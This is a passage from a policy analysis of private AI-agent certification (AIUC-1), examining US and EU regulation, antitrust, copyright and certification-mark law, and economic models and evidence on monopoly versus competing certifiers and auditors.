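This work may well reveal more about a dangerous model than a certificate would, but it does not hold the four assessors to one standard or give other companies a result they can compare with their own. The Accord is far from creating a standard-setting monopoly. AIUC-1 would also be a poor basis for these audits, because its requirements on large-scale misuse rely mostly on test results from the developer being audited.

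The minimum standards could change this if the six companies wrote one document together and later asked their business customers to follow it. The arrangement would then resemble the card companies' PCI DSS. If each company wrote its own standards, the Accord would be much less likely to lead to a single private standard, but also much less likely to produce a common measure of safety.

Congress could still overrule part of what the states are doing. A House bill, the Great American AI Act, grew out of a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). The draft would stop states from regulating how companies develop models but let them regulate how people use AI. California's plan for testing models during training would be the most likely to be blocked, while audits of a finished product, such as an agent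 that handles refunds, would be more likely to survive.

Representative Jay Obernolte, who wrote the draft bill with Representative Lori Trahan, said in November that it could pass before the end of the year. The National Governors Association wants Congress to leave state protections in place. Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is still a proposal, so it gives no auditor legal standing. Democrats won both houses in November, but it is unclear what AI legislation they will pursue. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster.

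### Europe approves the standard

The EU focuses on approving the text of a standard, while California focuses on the auditor. Article 40 of the AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models and of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A developer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and a regulator that disagrees has to show why. If the standard covers record-keeping but not cybersecurity, the developer still has to show that it meets the cybersecurity requirements some other way.

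The European Commission requests a standard, and a recognised European standards body, such as CEN or CENELEC, writes and adopts it. The Commission then checks the standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity begins only with that citation, so the standard that CEN and CENELEC published in July 2026 did not carry it on publication. A member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation. If the standards bodies refuse a request or miss the deadline, the Commission can write "common specifications" that give developers the same presumption, which makes it harder for the bodies to delay the law by withholding a text.

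Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but the standard still has considerable legal effect. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over defective crushed stone, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body writes it, so the Court can interpret it.

Harmonised standards can also remove the need for an outside auditor. For most of the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, developers assess their own systems. Developers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can choose to do the same if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, they have to pay a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. Avoiding that cost is a much more definite reward for following a standard than California's wording,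 "relevant to, but not conclusive of".

AIUC cannot secure the presumption of conformity for AIUC-1 on its own. Only the recognised European standards bodies can adopt a European standard, and even the popular ISO/IEC 42001 does not carry the presumption. A European developer could use an AIUC-1 report as part of its evidence, but it would still have to show how the report addressed each legal requirement. To get more than that, AIUC would have to persuade a European committee to adopt its requirements, and the committee could change them.

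## What competition, copyright and trademark law allow an owner to do

If nearly every buyer of AI agents demanded AIUC-1, AIUC could raise its fees, drop an auditor or rewrite the requirements without the approval of a European committee or a Californian agency, and a seller that refused to accept the changes would lose customers. The fourth premise is that the law would allow this. In the United States it mostly would, because American antitrust law restricts how a monopolist treats its rivals much more than what it charges its customers. European competition law protects customers more, though usually after years of delay.

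### Monopoly power and exclusion in the United States

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the antitrust statute of 1890, forbids companies to monopolise a market. Since *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), courts have found a violation only if a company has monopoly power in a relevant market and gained or kept that power by improper means. High prices alone do not count as improper means. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said the chance to charge monopoly prices, at least for a while, is part of what encourages companies to take risks and innovate. Lower courts still apply the rule strictly. In June 2026 a federal judge in Florida dismissed claims that a boat-sales platform had abused its position through acquisitions, exclusionary contracts and higher prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boats Group Beats Online Vessel Listings Market Monopoly Claims* (2026).

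Many cases fail even earlier, because the result depends on how the court defines the market. Suppose companies hold 900 AIUC-1 certificates, 100 certificates from rival schemes for AI agents, and 5,000 other assurance reports on AI systems. AIUC would have 90% of the market for agent certificates but only 15% of the market for AI assurance. A court would choose between these figures by asking what buyers accept as a substitute.

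*Riley v. Info. Sys. Audit & Control Assoc* (2023) concerned an arrangement that closely resembles AIUC's with its auditors. ISACA, a professional association, owns CMMI, a model for rating how well companies run their processes. According to the complaint, as summarised in A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of Illinois Grants Motion To Dismiss In Antitrust Action* (2023), Carnegie Mellon University developed the model, and a good rating can help a company win government contracts. Licensed appraisers rate the companies, and ISACA checks their work before accepting the results. Three appraisers sued after ISACA ended their contracts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the case because they alleged a monopoly over ISACA's own product, and a company's own product does not generally count as a market.

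The appraisers had no lawyer and had not explained what a company might use instead of CMMI. The judge gave them three weeks to try again. A better-prepared plaintiff can get further. In *Sky Federal Credit Union v. Fair Isaac Corporation* (2023), the same court let a Section 2 claim proceed against FICO, which owns a widely used credit score. The plaintiffs said FICO's contracts with credit bureaus held back a competing score. An auditor suing AIUC would similarly need evidence that buyers refuse other certificates and that AIUC had acted to keep rivals out.

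Showing that buyers all demand the same certificate would not prove an illegal agreement. A doctors' association accused a medical certification board of conspiring with 80% of American hospitals, and with health insurers, to make doctors keep their certification. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, rejected the claim, according to A&O Shearman's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Section 1 Complaint Against Medical Board*. Hospitals can each decide that they want a familiar certificate, and so can purchasing departments, so the third premise could come true without an illegal agreement.

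### Dropping an auditor, selling insurance and changing the rules

Under American law, a monopolist has only a narrow duty to do business with its competitors. The main precedent in the competitors' favour is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three of Aspen's four ski areas had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth for years. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at the full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against it because it had given up sales for no apparent reason except to hurt the smaller company.

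*Trinko* confined that precedent to unusual facts. A customer of a Verizon rival complained that Verizon was slow to connect competitors to its local telephone network. The Court held that antitrust law did not require Verizon to help its competitors, although telecommunications law did. It worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and require judges to set prices and terms, which it thought they were poorly suited to do.

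An audit firm with a rival certificate might still have a case. Suppose the firm brings AIUC 40 clients a year, each worth $30,000 in testing fees, and AIUC cancels its authorisation soon after the firm launches a competing standard. AIUC has then given up $1.2 million a year by ending a profitable relationship, much as the ski company did. The case would be far weaker if AIUC had evidence of careless audits or could easily send the same clients to another firm. A firm that AIUC had never authorised would have almost no case.

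AIUC would run a greater risk if it let auditors keep their authorisation only if they did not work with competing standards. Courts treat such exclusive contracts as unlawful when they close off so much of the market that rivals cannot compete effectively. A new scheme could find other auditors if AIUC had exclusive contracts with two of them, but perhaps not if it had contracts like these with every large firm with trained staff.

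Tying, which means selling one product only to customers who also buy another, can also be illegal. AIUC requires a certificate before it offers insurance, but companies can buy the certificate alone. The danger to competition would come if AIUC refused to certify companies that did not buy its insurance. A plaintiff would generally have to show that certification and insurance are separate products, that AIUC has market power in certification, and that it used this power to force a substantial volume of insurance sales. Federal law exempts some state-regulated insurance business from antitrust law, but the exemption does not cover coercion.

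A recent case suggests that courts would be more lenient about AIUC's control of testing. Psychiatrists and neurologists sued the board that certifies them, claiming that it illegally tied its certificate to its own programme for maintaining certification. A divided Seventh Circuit panel upheld the dismissal of the suit in October 2025 (Clough 2025, *7th Circ. Won't Revive Antitrust Suit Against Psychiatry Board*). According to JD Supra's *The Seventh Circuit Affirms the American Board of Psychiatry and Neurology's Win*, the majority found that the programme was not reasonably interchangeable with the courses doctors buy from others to keep their licences. AIUC could make a similar argument about its quarterly retests, which maintain one particular certificate, but hardly about liability insurance, which other companies sell for AI systems.

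Sudden changes to the requirements are also difficult to challenge. After Kodak brought out a new small camera and film in 1972, a competitor argued that it should have had advance notice to prepare compatible products. In *Berkey Photo v. Eastman Kodak* (1979), the federal appeals court in New York held that Kodak had no duty to give such notice. But courts do not excuse every change that a company calls an improvement. In 2001, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia held Microsoft liable for several changes to Windows that discouraged people from using a rival's browser, because Microsoft had not justified them.

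AIUC could therefore immediately add a test for a newly discovered attack, even if small sellers struggled to pass it. A rule requiring agents to keep logs in a format only AIUC's software could read would be more suspect, particularly if an open format worked as well. Most changes to a safety standard will fall between these examples, and judges will be reluctant to overrule an owner that can point to some safety benefit.

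### Europe's wider duty to license

Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty forbids a company from abusing a dominant position, for example by imposing unfair prices or trading conditions. A dominant company may also have to license its intellectual property in exceptional circumstances. The EU's Court of Justice set out the conditions in *IMS Health* (2004), a dispute about a privately owned standard.

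IMS sold reports on medicine sales in Germany. It divided the country into 1,860 areas, each small enough to be useful to a drug company but large enough to keep the sales of individual pharmacies private. Drug companies helped design the map and then built their own systems around it. A competitor found that customers did not want data divided up any other way, and IMS refused to license its copyright. The Court held that such a refusal is abusive if:

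- the competitor cannot do business without the copyrighted material;
- it wants to offer a new product for which there is potential demand;
- the refusal has no objective justification; and
- the refusal would eliminate competition in the market the competitor wants to enter.

The Court added that whether a competitor can do without a standard depends partly on how much customers helped to design it and what switching to another would cost them. Both factors would count against AIUC if it became dominant in Europe, because the consortium's members helped to develop AIUC-1 and some of their companies have arranged their records to fit it. But a rival might fail the requirement to offer a new product if it only wanted to issue AIUC-1 certificates more cheaply. It would have a better argument if it wanted to combine AIUC-1 with continuous monitoring of an agent.

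European courts have since become more willing to order access. In 2007 the EU's lower court upheld the European Commission's decision against Microsoft for refusing to give competitors the information their server software needed to work properly with Windows. The court accepted that the refusal had held back technical development, even though the Commission had not identified a specific new product the refusal had blocked. In 2025 the Court of Justice went further in a case about Android Auto, Google's software for using phone apps in cars. It held that when a dominant company builds a digital platform for outsiders to use, refusing access can be abusive even if the outsider could survive without it. An auditor could argue that AIUC has likewise opened its scheme to other firms, although a certification scheme is not quite a digital platform.

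Members of standards bodies often agree to give up some of this freedom. A mobile phone standard, for instance, may require a technology that one company has patented. Before adopting the standard, the standards body usually asks the company to promise to license the patent on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A phone maker can then sue if the company demands an excessive royalty. In *Broadcom v. Qualcomm* (2007), an American appeals court held that making such a promise in bad faith can itself be monopolisation.

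AIUC has no standards body to satisfy, so nobody has had the same opportunity to demand such a promise. The Supreme Court's rulings against rigging standards committees, *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube*, are of little use here because AIUC does not need to win a committee vote. The AICPA is probably in the best position to ask for fair terms, since its partnership gives AIUC access to SOC 2 customers.

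### The billing codes that Medicare agreed to use

The American Medical Association (AMA) owns a list of more than 6,000 medical procedures, each with a five-digit code. In 1977 Congress told the agency that ran Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, to adopt a uniform code for doctors' services. The agency chose the AMA's list. The AMA let it use the codes for free, and in return the agency promised to require them in its programmes and not to use any other system.

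Practice Management, a publisher of medical books, bought copies of the AMA's list of codes for resale. After the AMA refused it a volume discount, the publisher sued for the right to print the codes itself. It argued that the list had become law, which nobody can own, and that the AMA had misused its copyright. The Ninth Circuit rejected the first argument and accepted the second in *Practice Management Information Corporation v. American Medical Association* (1997).

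The AMA kept its copyright because the court thought copyright gave it a reason to maintain the codes, and nobody had shown that users had trouble getting them. Underwriters Laboratories and ASME were among those that filed briefs, and nonprofit standards writers warned that they could not continue if they lost their rights whenever a government adopted their work. But the AMA could not use its copyright to make the agency promise not to use competing codes. The agency could choose a single system for convenience, as long as the licence let it change its mind.

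The publisher did not have to prove an antitrust violation, so it could avoid the expensive argument about market definition that defeated ISACA's appraisers. But copyright misuse is a defence for someone accused of copying, and it lasts only as long as the misuse does. The AMA could regain its power to sue by dropping the exclusive clause, and the agency could then keep using only the AMA's codes. The court noted that competitors could still invent a better system and lobby for its adoption. But they would have had to persuade doctors and insurers to abandon codes they had used on forms for years.

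The ruling would matter if AIUC licensed AIUC-1 to the AICPA or a state agency on condition that it use no competing standard for agents. A rival that AIUC sued for copying the text could then raise misuse as a defence. The defence would fail if the AICPA simply preferred AIUC-1. AIUC is also free to lobby California to put AIUC-1 on an official list, because the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, but the AMA could not rely on that right to defend a contract clause.

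Even a successful defence would not help a competing certifier much. The certifier could print AIUC's requirements, but it would still lack AIUC's test scenarios and the right to issue a certificate with AIUC's name on it.

### Paying to use a securities number

Almost every share and bond issued in the United States has a nine-character identifier called a CUSIP. Its international equivalent, the ISIN, follows an ISO standard, and American ISINs contain the CUSIP. Banks need these numbers to settle trades and report to regulators. The American Bankers Association owns the CUSIP system, and for decades Standard & Poor's (S&P) ran it on the association's behalf. S&P was therefore the only body that could issue American ISINs.

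S&P charged banks for using the numbers even when they got them from another data supplier. European financial firms complained in 2008. In November 2009 the European Commission took the preliminary view that the fees were unfairly high, and two years later it made S&P's promises to change the fees legally binding. Under the terms in the Commission's announcement, in Mondo Visione's *Antitrust* (2011), banks in the European Economic Area that got the numbers indirectly would pay nothing, and direct users could buy a daily file for $15,000 a year, adjusted for inflation. The promises lasted five years, and S&P risked a fine of up to 10% of its turnover if it broke them. The European fund industry's association estimated that the changes would save about $100 million a year, according to A-Team Insight's *Efama Applauds EU Commission Decision to Protect European ISIN Data Users*.

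The case matters because the Commission objected to the price itself. McGuireWoods' *EU/UK Competition Law Newsletter* (2011) called this the case's most interesting feature. But the Commission had an unusual advantage, because ISO's own rule was that numbering agencies should only recover their costs and should charge nothing to users they did not serve. With AIUC-1, officials would have to work out a fair price from scratch. If a certificate cost $100,000 and AIUC spent $40,000 on testing and administration, they would have to decide how much of the remaining $60,000 was a reasonable reward for developing the standard and risking failure. S&P also settled, so the Commission never had to prove that S&P's prices were illegal.

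American customers have had to rely on a private lawsuit. In March 2022, the month S&P sold the business to FactSet for $1.925 billion, three financial firms sued S&P, FactSet and the bankers' association. The plaintiffs say that plain serial numbers cannot be copyrighted, but that the defendants used copyright claims to make firms sign licences. If a firm refused, its data supplier could remove the numbers from its feed, which would make the rest of the data almost useless.

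In June 2022 the judge declined to rule early on whether anyone can copyright the numbers (WatersTechnology, *Federal court denies motion for early judgement on Cusip numbers’ copyrightability*). In July 2023 she dismissed several claims but let the monopolisation claim under Section 2 proceed. She has since certified a class of customers, so the three firms can sue on behalf of many others, and the case is heading for trial or settlement talks (WatersTechnology, *Federal court moves to certify class in Cusip antitrust suit*). No court has yet decided whether the defendants broke the law.

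The lawsuit shows how a customer might challenge the owner of a standard in the United States. The plaintiffs complain about the fees, but their antitrust claim also depends on the threat to cut off data and on licence terms that they say prevent competition. Their alternative argument is that the bankers' association promised to license the numbers on fair terms when a national standards committee adopted them. A customer of AIUC could not cite a similar promise.

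The case also shows how slow the remedy is, since it took more than three and a half years to reach class certification. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, so it would have issued at least 14 versions in that time. A small seller that lost its certificate over one of them would probably have run out of customers, or found another way to win them, long before trial.

### When a private standard becomes law

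Copyright gives an owner less control once a government adopts the owner's text as law. Peter Veeck posted online the building codes of two small Texas towns, which had adopted a private organisation's model code. The organisation demanded that he take them down. He sued for a ruling that he had not infringed its copyright, and it countersued. In 2002 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for Veeck, holding that the code entered the public domain when it became the towns' law. The majority distinguished the case from those in which a law only refers to an outside work, such as the American Medical Association's billing codes.

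Later courts have mainly handled those references through fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the appeals court for the District of Columbia allowed a nonprofit to post standards that laws had incorporated by reference. Under this approach, the owners keep their copyright but cannot stop that kind of publication.

On 7 April 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, extended similar reasoning to a business. UpCodes lets anyone with a free account read building codes on its website and sells subscriptions for extra features. It posted ten standards from ASTM, a large American standards body. Philadelphia had made them part of its law by adopting a building code that refers to them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) explains that the court thought UpCodes was likely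 to win because it published the standards to tell people what the law required and could not do that without copying them in full, including the non-mandatory parts, which could help readers understand the rest.

ASTM had already updated nine of the ten standards, and the court did not know how much of its income came from standards that had become law. The ruling is therefore preliminary, and evidence of large losses could still change the result. Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* objects that the court let UpCodes rely on a worthy aim when UpCodes had simply reproduced ASTM's work. The objection has some force, since a builder can use UpCodes' copy for the same purpose as ASTM's. But if the court had ruled the other way, people might have had to pay a private organisation to find out what the law required.

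Europe has reached a similar result through its rules on public documents. Two nonprofits asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly about toy safety. In Case C-588/21 P (2024), the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to release them, because harmonised standards form part of EU law and there was an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Court did not decide whether copyright protects such standards. People can use the same argument to request the AI Act's harmonised standards, which would otherwise cost money to read.

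AIUC would lose little under these cases because it already lets anyone read AIUC-1 for free. If a state made a dated version compulsory, a website could probably repost that version, but the copy would fall behind AIUC's own text within three months. The rulings also do not clearly allow a rival to copy the requirements into its own commercial scheme, because the rival would be selling certificates rather than informing the public about the law. The rival's best protection is its right to require the same safeguards in its own words.

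### What the owner of a certification mark owes to applicants

A rival that tests for the same things still can't call its certificate AIUC-1. American trademark law has a category, the certification mark, for names and symbols that show buyers a product meets someone's requirements. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, imposes duties on the mark's owner in return for protection. Anyone the mark harms, or the Federal Trade Commission, can ask to cancel its registration if the owner makes or sells the goods or services it certifies, lets people use the mark for purposes other than certification, fails to control its use, or "discriminately refuses to certify" products that meet the requirements.

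These rules would stop some obvious abuses. Competitors could challenge AIUC's registration if it sold and certified its own customer-service agent, or if it refused to certify a qualifying agent because the agent's maker had criticised AIUC. The owner also cannot easily use its licences to prevent such challenges. In *Idaho Potato Commission v. M & M Produce* (2003), the Second Circuit refused to enforce a clause barring a licensed potato packer from challenging the commission's marks, because the public has an interest in keeping certification honest.

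These duties have large gaps, however. They apply only to a name registered as a certification mark, not to an ordinary trademark that the owner licenses. They bar the owner from making the certified product but not from selling insurance for it, and they don't regulate its fees. The owner can change its requirements at any time, as long as it applies the new ones evenly. The duty to certify covers sellers whose products qualify, not audit firms that want permission to do the checking.

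Even a seller would have trouble proving that its product qualified. Suppose AIUC says that an agent failed 40 of 5,000 attacks but will not reveal which ones. The seller can hire another laboratory, but a good result on different attacks would not prove AIUC wrong. A procedure for retesting by an independent laboratory would make the legal duty far more useful. The penalty is also badly suited to the problem. Cancelling the mark would not give the rejected seller a certificate or compensate it for lost sales, and it could weaken a mark that every other certified company has paid for.

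The EU asks for more information in advance. An applicant for an EU certification mark must file rules explaining what the mark certifies, how it will test products and who may use the mark. It must also file any amendments and may not be in the business of supplying what it certifies. The owner still writes the rules, although customers can hold it to them.

Competitors have some freedom to mention another company's mark. A laboratory could probably advertise that it had tested an agent "against the published AIUC-1 requirements" if it made clear that AIUC had not certified the result. It would still have to word the claim carefully. A training company once described some instructors who held the CISSP, a security qualification, as "Master CISSP", although the qualification's owner had no "Master" grade. In 2016 the Second Circuit revived the owner's lawsuit, partly because such wording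 might mislead people about what the owner had certified.

The fourth premise is therefore mostly true for a lone owner in the United States. High fees and demanding revisions are usually lawful there, but contracts that keep auditors or partners away from rivals could make the owner liable. The table covers the case where nearly every buyer demands the owner's certificate.

| Conduct | US competition law | EU competition law | Copyright law | US certification-mark law |
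|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging high fees | Lawful in itself | Unlawful if the fees are unfairly high, which is hard to prove | Sets no limit on the price of a certificate | Sets no limit |
| Refusing to authorise an auditor | Usually lawful, but risky if it punishes work for a rival | Can be unlawful if it shuts out competition without good reason | Lets the auditor test for the same things in its own words | Protects sellers whose products qualify, not auditors |
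| Certifying only sellers that buy the owner's insurance | Can be unlawful tying | Can be an abuse | Misuse may be a defence if a copyright licence imposes the condition | Grounds for cancellation if the product meets the requirements |
| Changing requirements suddenly | Usually lawful if the change improves safety | Can be an abuse if it excludes rivals or treats customers unfairly | May let others republish a version that has become law | Lawful if the owner applies the change evenly |

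## One certifier or several: monopoly against a race to the bottom

A scheme owner that can lawfully raise its fees and rewrite its requirements harms the public only if some realistic alternative would do better. The fifth premise is that one would, and the obvious candidate is competition. If sellers of AI agents could choose among several certifiers, none could charge much more than its costs. But each seller would also be choosing who assesses it, and might prefer a lenient certifier to a cheap one. Economists have modelled both the high fees that monopoly can bring and the lax standards that competition can bring.

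### Why a monopolist may tell buyers very little

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that can discover a product's quality and decide how much to publish about it. At first, only the seller knows the quality. The certifier announces its fee and its rule for publishing results, and the seller decides whether to pay. Lizzeri found that in a class of such markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether a product meets some minimal standard, and can keep a large share of the gains from trade.

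To see why, suppose AI agents are equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100,000 to a buyer, and testing costs nothing. If the certifier publishes each agent's exact value, its best fee is $25,000. Only sellers with agents worth more than $50,000 will pay that, so the certifier earns an average of $12,500 per seller. If it instead gives every applicant the same pass, it can charge just under $50,000. Buyers will assume an agent without the pass is worthless and offer nothing for it, but they will pay $50,000, the average value, for an agent with the pass. Every seller then buys the pass, and the certifier earns about four times as much while buyers learn nothing about which agents are better.

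A rival certifier could upset this arrangement by charging $10,000 to publish an agent's exact value. The seller of a $90,000 agent would switch, because it could sell the agent for its full value. As sellers of the best agents left, buyers would pay less for an agent with the plain pass, and sellers of the next best would leave too. Lizzeri found that competition can lead to full disclosure in this way.

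Like the monopolist's pass, an AIUC-1 certificate does not show how well an agent did in the tests. This is normal for a pass/fail label, and *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories typically keep exact results confidential. But sellers in Lizzeri's model know their own quality, while companies often don't know how their AI agents will fail, which is one reason to pay for tests.

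In *Certification Design with Common Values*, Asseyer and Weksler (2024) studied sellers who at first know no more about their products' quality than buyers do. If better products are also worth more to the seller, a monopolist offers a precise test at a fee so high that only some sellers take it. A less precise certificate could then inform the market better, because more sellers would buy it. The simple Energy Star label, for instance, covers 96% of American dishwashers. A certificate that reports only a pass is therefore weak evidence that a certifier is exploiting its position. Companies can also improve their agents to pass. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) found that a certifier gives sellers more reason to raise quality, though they still provide less than they would if buyers knew the quality themselves.

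### Why several certifiers may be less honest

Lizzeri's certifier hides information but never lies. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) asked when a certifier would refuse a bribe. In his main model, a new seller arrives in each period with a product whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The certifier can measure the quality at cost *c*, or sell a false top rating without measuring it. Buyers discover the true quality after they buy and never again trust a certifier that has lied to them.

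If an honest certificate costs *p*, an uncertified product also sells for *p* in this model. A seller with a worthless product would get 1 with a false top rating, so it will pay a bribe of up to 1 − *p*. Bribes often take the form of awkward favours, so the certifier values this one at only λ(1 − *p*), where λ is at most 1. If it stays honest, it can expect a profit of (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*) in every later period. It counts each dollar it will earn next period as worth δ dollars today. It therefore refuses the bribe if

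δ / (1 − δ) × (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*) ≥ λ(1 − *p*).

If *p* = 0.25, *c* = 0 and λ = 0.5, the bribe is worth 0.375 to the certifier and its honest profit is 0.125 a period. To stay honest, it must value its future profits at three periods' profit or more, which requires a δ of at least 0.75. If two certifiers split the market, each earns half as much but is offered the same bribe, so the minimum δ rises to 0.86. A certifier with a δ of 0.8 would refuse the bribe as a monopolist but accept it as one of two competitors.

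Strausz concluded that honest certification is a natural monopoly. Price competition pushes the fee down to the lowest level that can keep a certifier honest, and only a certifier with the whole market can stay honest at that fee. The fee may even have to exceed the ordinary monopoly price, because a higher fee leaves less money for bribes.

In AI auditing, the "bribe" is more likely to be a promise of repeat business than a cash payment. Strausz's model fits best when failures are frequent and visible. Customers will soon notice if a certified agent keeps paying unauthorised refunds. But an agent that is easy to misuse for cyberattacks may never encounter a skilled attacker, and a single failure would not prove that the certifier had lied. If buyers detected only one false certificate in ten, the certifier in the example would stay honest only if its future business were worth about 30 periods'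 profit, rather than three.

Strausz also assumes that customers can do without a certifier they no longer trust. OSHA could not simply drop Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in the 1990s, even when it doubted some of UL's programmes. A sole certifier of AI agents would have the most to lose from a scandal, but its customers would also find it hardest to leave.

### What happened when rating agencies competed

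Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, offer the best-known evidence. They once charged investors for ratings, but most switched to charging borrowers in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share reports without paying. AI evaluators work under a similar arrangement. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan pointed out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that they sign contracts with the companies they evaluate.

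In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, began to designate some credit-rating agencies as "nationally recognized". Regulators also used ratings to decide how much capital banks and insurers needed and which bonds some of them could hold. This made ratings hard to avoid and protected the established agencies from newcomers. By 2008, three recognised agencies had more than 90% of the market. Standard & Poor's charged most companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, or $212,500 for a $500 million bond.

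Scholl writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that before the financial crisis, a bank that could not get the top rating for a package of loans would take it to a more compliant agency. *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014) recounts that the head of Moody's suggested in a 2007 memorandum that competition might penalise accurate ratings. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but some later research supported him.

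Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, a competitor of Moody's and Standard & Poor's whose share of corporate bond ratings rose from about 10% to a third in the decade from the mid-1990s. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare the two older agencies' ratings under more and less competition. Where Fitch grew, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted default less accurately. The effect was modest; an earlier draft, *Reputation and competition* (2009), estimated that when Fitch's share of an industry rose by 14 percentage points, about one company in nine was rated one step higher, such as A− instead of BBB+.

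Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, disagreed. They found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after adjusting for unobserved differences between industries. Results from other markets are also mixed. Becker and Milbourn acknowledge a study in which ratings of insurance companies improved after Standard & Poor's challenged a monopolist. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that the two older agencies gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Competition can therefore weaken ratings but does not always do so.

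Making buyers pay instead might not solve the problem. Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that a certifier paid by buyers profits from their uncertainty, so it sets its price to keep the market less transparent. A certifier paid by sellers lacks that incentive, because good sellers pay to stand out.

### The Gujarat experiment

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same conflict of interest. Those with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They randomly selected about half of 473 factories for it, while the rest went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

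- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900. The other factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, which was probably too little to cover proper measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

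Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers put the figure at 59%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the factory neither chose nor paid them.

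Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Better audits helped because the regulator could act on them, even by cutting off a factory's electricity. An honest report on an AI agent would achieve less if, at worst, it led the agent's maker to choose a different certificate.

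The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors.

Applying the system to AI would also be harder because emissions are much easier to remeasure than an agent's safety. Two honest laboratories could get different results from the same agent because they tried different attacks or its maker had updated it between tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that we can learn much from results beyond the settings of the test. A bonus for matching another laboratory's results might therefore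 reward auditors for running the most predictable tests. AI auditors may also need months to understand a complicated product, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

Even so, random rechecks could be affordable. If a second laboratory charged $30,000 to retest an agent, retesting 20 of every 100 would add $6,000 to the cost of each certificate. A large gap between the original result and the retest would be a reason to investigate the auditor, but would not prove that it had cheated.

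### Competing auditors and competing standards

Gujarat's auditors competed to apply one set of public pollution limits, which they had not written, and many still gave false reports to please their clients. When standards compete as well, a seller can also look for easier requirements, and then nobody has to falsify a report.

| Arrangement | Example | What a seller can shop for | Main advantage |
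|---|---|---|---|
| One owner writes the standard and runs the tests | AIUC-1's technical tests | Nothing | The owner has a lot to lose from a scandal |
| Several auditors apply one standard | SOC 2, or electrical products after 1988 | Price, speed or a lenient auditor | A seller can leave an expensive auditor |
| Several certifiers each apply their own standard | Credit ratings, or Connecticut's pilot | All of these, and easier requirements | One bad requirement does not bind everyone |

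Competing standards are most useful when nobody knows which tests work, as is often true for AI. A new certifier can try a better method without persuading the established one to adopt it. But buyers must be able to tell that the method is better, or the new certifier may find it easier to win business by being lenient.

The fifth premise is therefore true only for some alternatives. A monopoly could well be better than a market in which sellers pick the easiest of several standards, but it would probably be worse than a system in which several auditors apply one public standard, an outsider assigns the auditors to clients, and a second laboratory rechecks some of their work.

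### Regulatory markets, private governance and mandatory insurance

The main proposals for private oversight of advanced AI rely on competition in different ways. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University favours "regulatory markets", in which governments set the safety results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The licensed verification organisations in California and Connecticut closely resemble this idea.

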